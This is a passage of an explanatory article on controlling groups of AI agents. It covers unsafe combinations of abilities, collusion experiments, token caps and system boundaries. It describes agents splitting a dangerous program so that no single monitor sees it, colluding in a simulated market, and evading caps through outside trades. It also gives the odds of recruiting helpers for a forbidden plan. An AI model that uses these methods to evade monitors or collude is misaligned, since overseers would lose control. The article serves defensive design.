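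Spera also states that even recognising a single minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. This seems wrong under the definition, because an operator can check a set by computing its closure once in full and once with each ability removed, and all of these computations are fast. The difficulty is in listing the sets and in knowing the rules to begin with, since the test cannot find a dangerous combination that nobody has written down.

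Spera examined 900 records of tasks that used several software tools to see how common joint rules are. In 42.6% of them, at least one step depended on several earlier abilities together. The share was 47.4% in one dataset and 36.5% in the other, and results for two more were pending. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure does not measure how often agents combine into something dangerous. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the first dataset and may have counted too many or too few. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera may have a commercial interest in their use.

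The model also covers only abilities, such as reading a file, that do not run out with use. The theorem therefore does not apply to agents that pool their token budgets, because tokens run out. An operator needs the ban on combinations for access and skills, and a shared meter for anything agents use up.

Once the company has found an unsafe combination of abilities, it can take one of them away from the group or require a person to approve the step that combines them. It can also keep the agents apart, but this works only while they have no way to contact each other, and OpenAI's agents found one in July 2026.

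### What agents could do and what they will do

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result about how agents behave. In their construction, sender 1 always transmits the number 1, and sender 2 the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program only if it receives a 1, and receiver 2 only if it receives a 2. Each agent is harmless alone, but a sender paired with the matching receiver causes the dangerous program to run.

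No list of approved agents can sort these pairs correctly. Sender 1 is harmless with receiver 2, and sender 2 is harmless with receiver 1, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. But that list would also allow sender 1 to work with receiver 1, which is dangerous. Certifying agents one at a time must therefore either admit some dangerous pairs or exclude some harmless ones.

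Spera's test would flag all four pairs, since each contains an agent that can send a number and one that can run the program. The test is fast because it covers everything the agents' abilities permit, whether or not they would ever do it. Predicting what they would actually do is much harder. Ten agents with 1,000 possible states each have 10³⁰ possible combined states. Franco and Gershenson prove that predicting whether a group will do something dangerous can be PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known general method for solving them can take an enormous amount of time. The result holds even when each agent is simple enough for an operator to check completely in moments.

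They also show how agents can run a dangerous program in pieces. One agent runs a harmless program and sends the output to a second agent, which feeds it into another harmless program. Together, the two programs do what the dangerous one would have done. A monitor that watches only one agent detects nothing wrong, even if it could recognise the whole program. A monitor that reads everything both agents do would face the same task as a monitor of a single agent. When the agents belong to different owners, each with its own monitor, there may be nobody who can see both halves.

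These are all proofs about simplified agents. They show that checks on single agents cannot be enough in general, but they do not estimate how often real agents would find such combinations or pay one another to complete them.

### Sanctions based on the joint outcome

An operator can also monitor the combined result of agents' actions and penalise the agents when it looks wrong. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models in a simulated market. Two agents each ran a firm and chose how much of each of two products to make in every round. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each mostly making one product and leaving the other to its rival.

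The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the agents just tried to maximise profit. Under the second, their instructions also banned collusion. Under the third, a published graph showed the states a firm could be in (good standing, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them. A program with no language model checked the market figures for signs of collusion and moved firms between states. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a suspended firm could sell nothing for several rounds. Firms could return to good standing if the market recovered.

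| Rules | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Three models played against themselves and one another, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, its score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

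Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a condition for deterrence. Let G be a firm's extra profit per round from collusion, p the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S the expected size of that penalty. Collusion does not pay when

p · S ≥ G

If G is 100 and p is 40%, the penalty has to be at least 250. With side payments, it may have to be larger. Suppose both firms gain 100 but the program penalises only one of them. The other can share the cost, so the penalty has to outweigh their joint gain of 200, which takes at least 500. This extension to side payments is an inference, because the firms in the experiment could not pay each other.

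The program did not need proof that the firms had agreed on anything, an advantage over legal rules that depend on agreement or intent. But it monitored how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from the same two measures. The firms may have learned to keep those figures down without competing much harder. The firms also received a notice of their status in every round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of repeated reminders.

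The program was far from a complete deterrent. It issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Fines mattered directly to these agents because they aimed to make a profit, but may not matter directly to agents that aim only to complete their tasks.

### Where the system ends

Every constraint so far covers a group that the operator has defined, but agents may be able to trade with someone outside it. In the running example, the ten agents have 200 dollars between them for paid sources. If an outside service sells the use of a language model at 5 dollars per million tokens, they could buy 40 million tokens, more than sixty times the group cap. The company's token meter would not count any of these. For the cap to limit the group's total token use, the company has to restrict what the agents can buy, for instance to sources from a list of approved publishers.

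Payments can also come from another firm's agents. One might do 50,000 tokens of work for agent B in return for a copy of B's findings. Neither firm's meter shows an excess, and neither firm can read the other's logs. The firms could share their records or use a common meter, but each would have to reveal what its agents are doing.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, considers a larger version of this problem in "sandbox economies", sets of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox's permeability is the degree to which it and the human economy can affect each other. One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, possibly with people overseeing the exchanges. The agents could then trade freely inside the sandbox while the authorities limited what crossed the boundary.

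For a single company, this could mean paying its agents in credits that buy only approved services. Total use would depend on how many credits the company issued and what they could buy, whatever bargains the agents made. However, agents can also trade favours and information without a currency, so the company would also have to control messages across the boundary.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value comes from dealing with the outside world. They also point out that no single party controls how permeable such an economy is, and that nobody may be able to see its overall state. They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge unless people coordinate to build something else. These are proposals and forecasts, and no experiment has yet shown whether exchange controls would hold against agents that tried to evade them.

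Besides ownership, an operator could draw the boundary by whether a set of agents behaves as one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as a collective agent if modeling it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts how it responds to changes. The members do not need to share a goal or know that they form a group. (Hammond here is Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, not the economist.)

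Jørgensen and colleagues first consider a common type of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part seeks the reward itself. The researchers prove that in a one-step version the pair still behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises the reward.

They also tested how well the idea works when the match is imperfect. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute, and the researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. They then predicted the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. When each country followed its median voter, the model's error was 88.6% lower than the error from always predicting the old levels. When a randomly chosen citizen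 decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than a constant prediction. How closely a group acts as one agent can therefore depend heavily on how its members reach decisions.

One of their results is, roughly, that a group cannot be a collective agent in any meaningful sense if every member keeps to a fixed strategy whatever changes elsewhere, and if the simplified model keeps all the information on which the group acts. The qualifier "meaningful" is needed because any group can be described as an agent that is indifferent to everything, but that description predicts nothing.

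Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. A company might take 20,000 tokens away from agent A and watch the others. If agent C takes over A's work and the project receives as much effort as before, the agents are responding much as one agent with a single budget would. That would be a reason to give them one cap, even if they had different owners and no one had found a payment between them. But an honest team with a good orchestrator would respond the same way, so the test can help the company decide which agents to count together, but it doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

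### Why keep limits on each agent

Per-agent limits are still useful under a group cap. If the company had only its shared budget of 600,000 tokens, an agent stuck in a loop could use all of it and stop the other nine. With a limit of 100,000 per agent, the same fault would leave 500,000 for the others.

In a test with 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan observed the value of containing faults. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The pair attempted each problem twice, once with at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 and its standard deviation from about 73,000 to about 3,200. The pair solved 52.9% of the problems with limits and 60.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The limits applied to a pair of agents working on one problem, but the same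 argument for containing faults applies to a single agent.

Per-agent limits can also make sharing fairer. When ten agents draw on one pool, those that act first or ask most often can take most of it. With a limit of 100,000 tokens each, at least six agents must draw on the pool before it is empty, but the other four could still get nothing. The company could prevent that by guaranteeing every agent 30,000 tokens and leaving the other 300,000 for whichever agents need them.

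Small limits also raise the number of agents that a forbidden plan needs. If a plan takes E tokens and each agent can use b, it needs at least E/b agents, rounded up. A plan that takes 500,000 tokens needs five agents with limits of 100,000, or ten with limits of 50,000. Suppose each helper that the first agent approaches has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting the plan. The chance that all of them go along with it is

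0.9⁴ ≈ 66% with four helpers, and 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% with nine

A larger group also has to exchange more messages, which gives the operator more chances to notice. But copies of one model may all make the same choice, in which case recruiting nine helpers is little harder than recruiting one. A mixture of models would help, as it did in the games with secret tools.

Lower per-agent limits can give honest agents more reason to trade, as in the earlier model of shadow prices. A company can offset this by letting agents request more from the shared pool. The requests would leave a record, and the group cap would hold even if the company granted every request the pool could cover.
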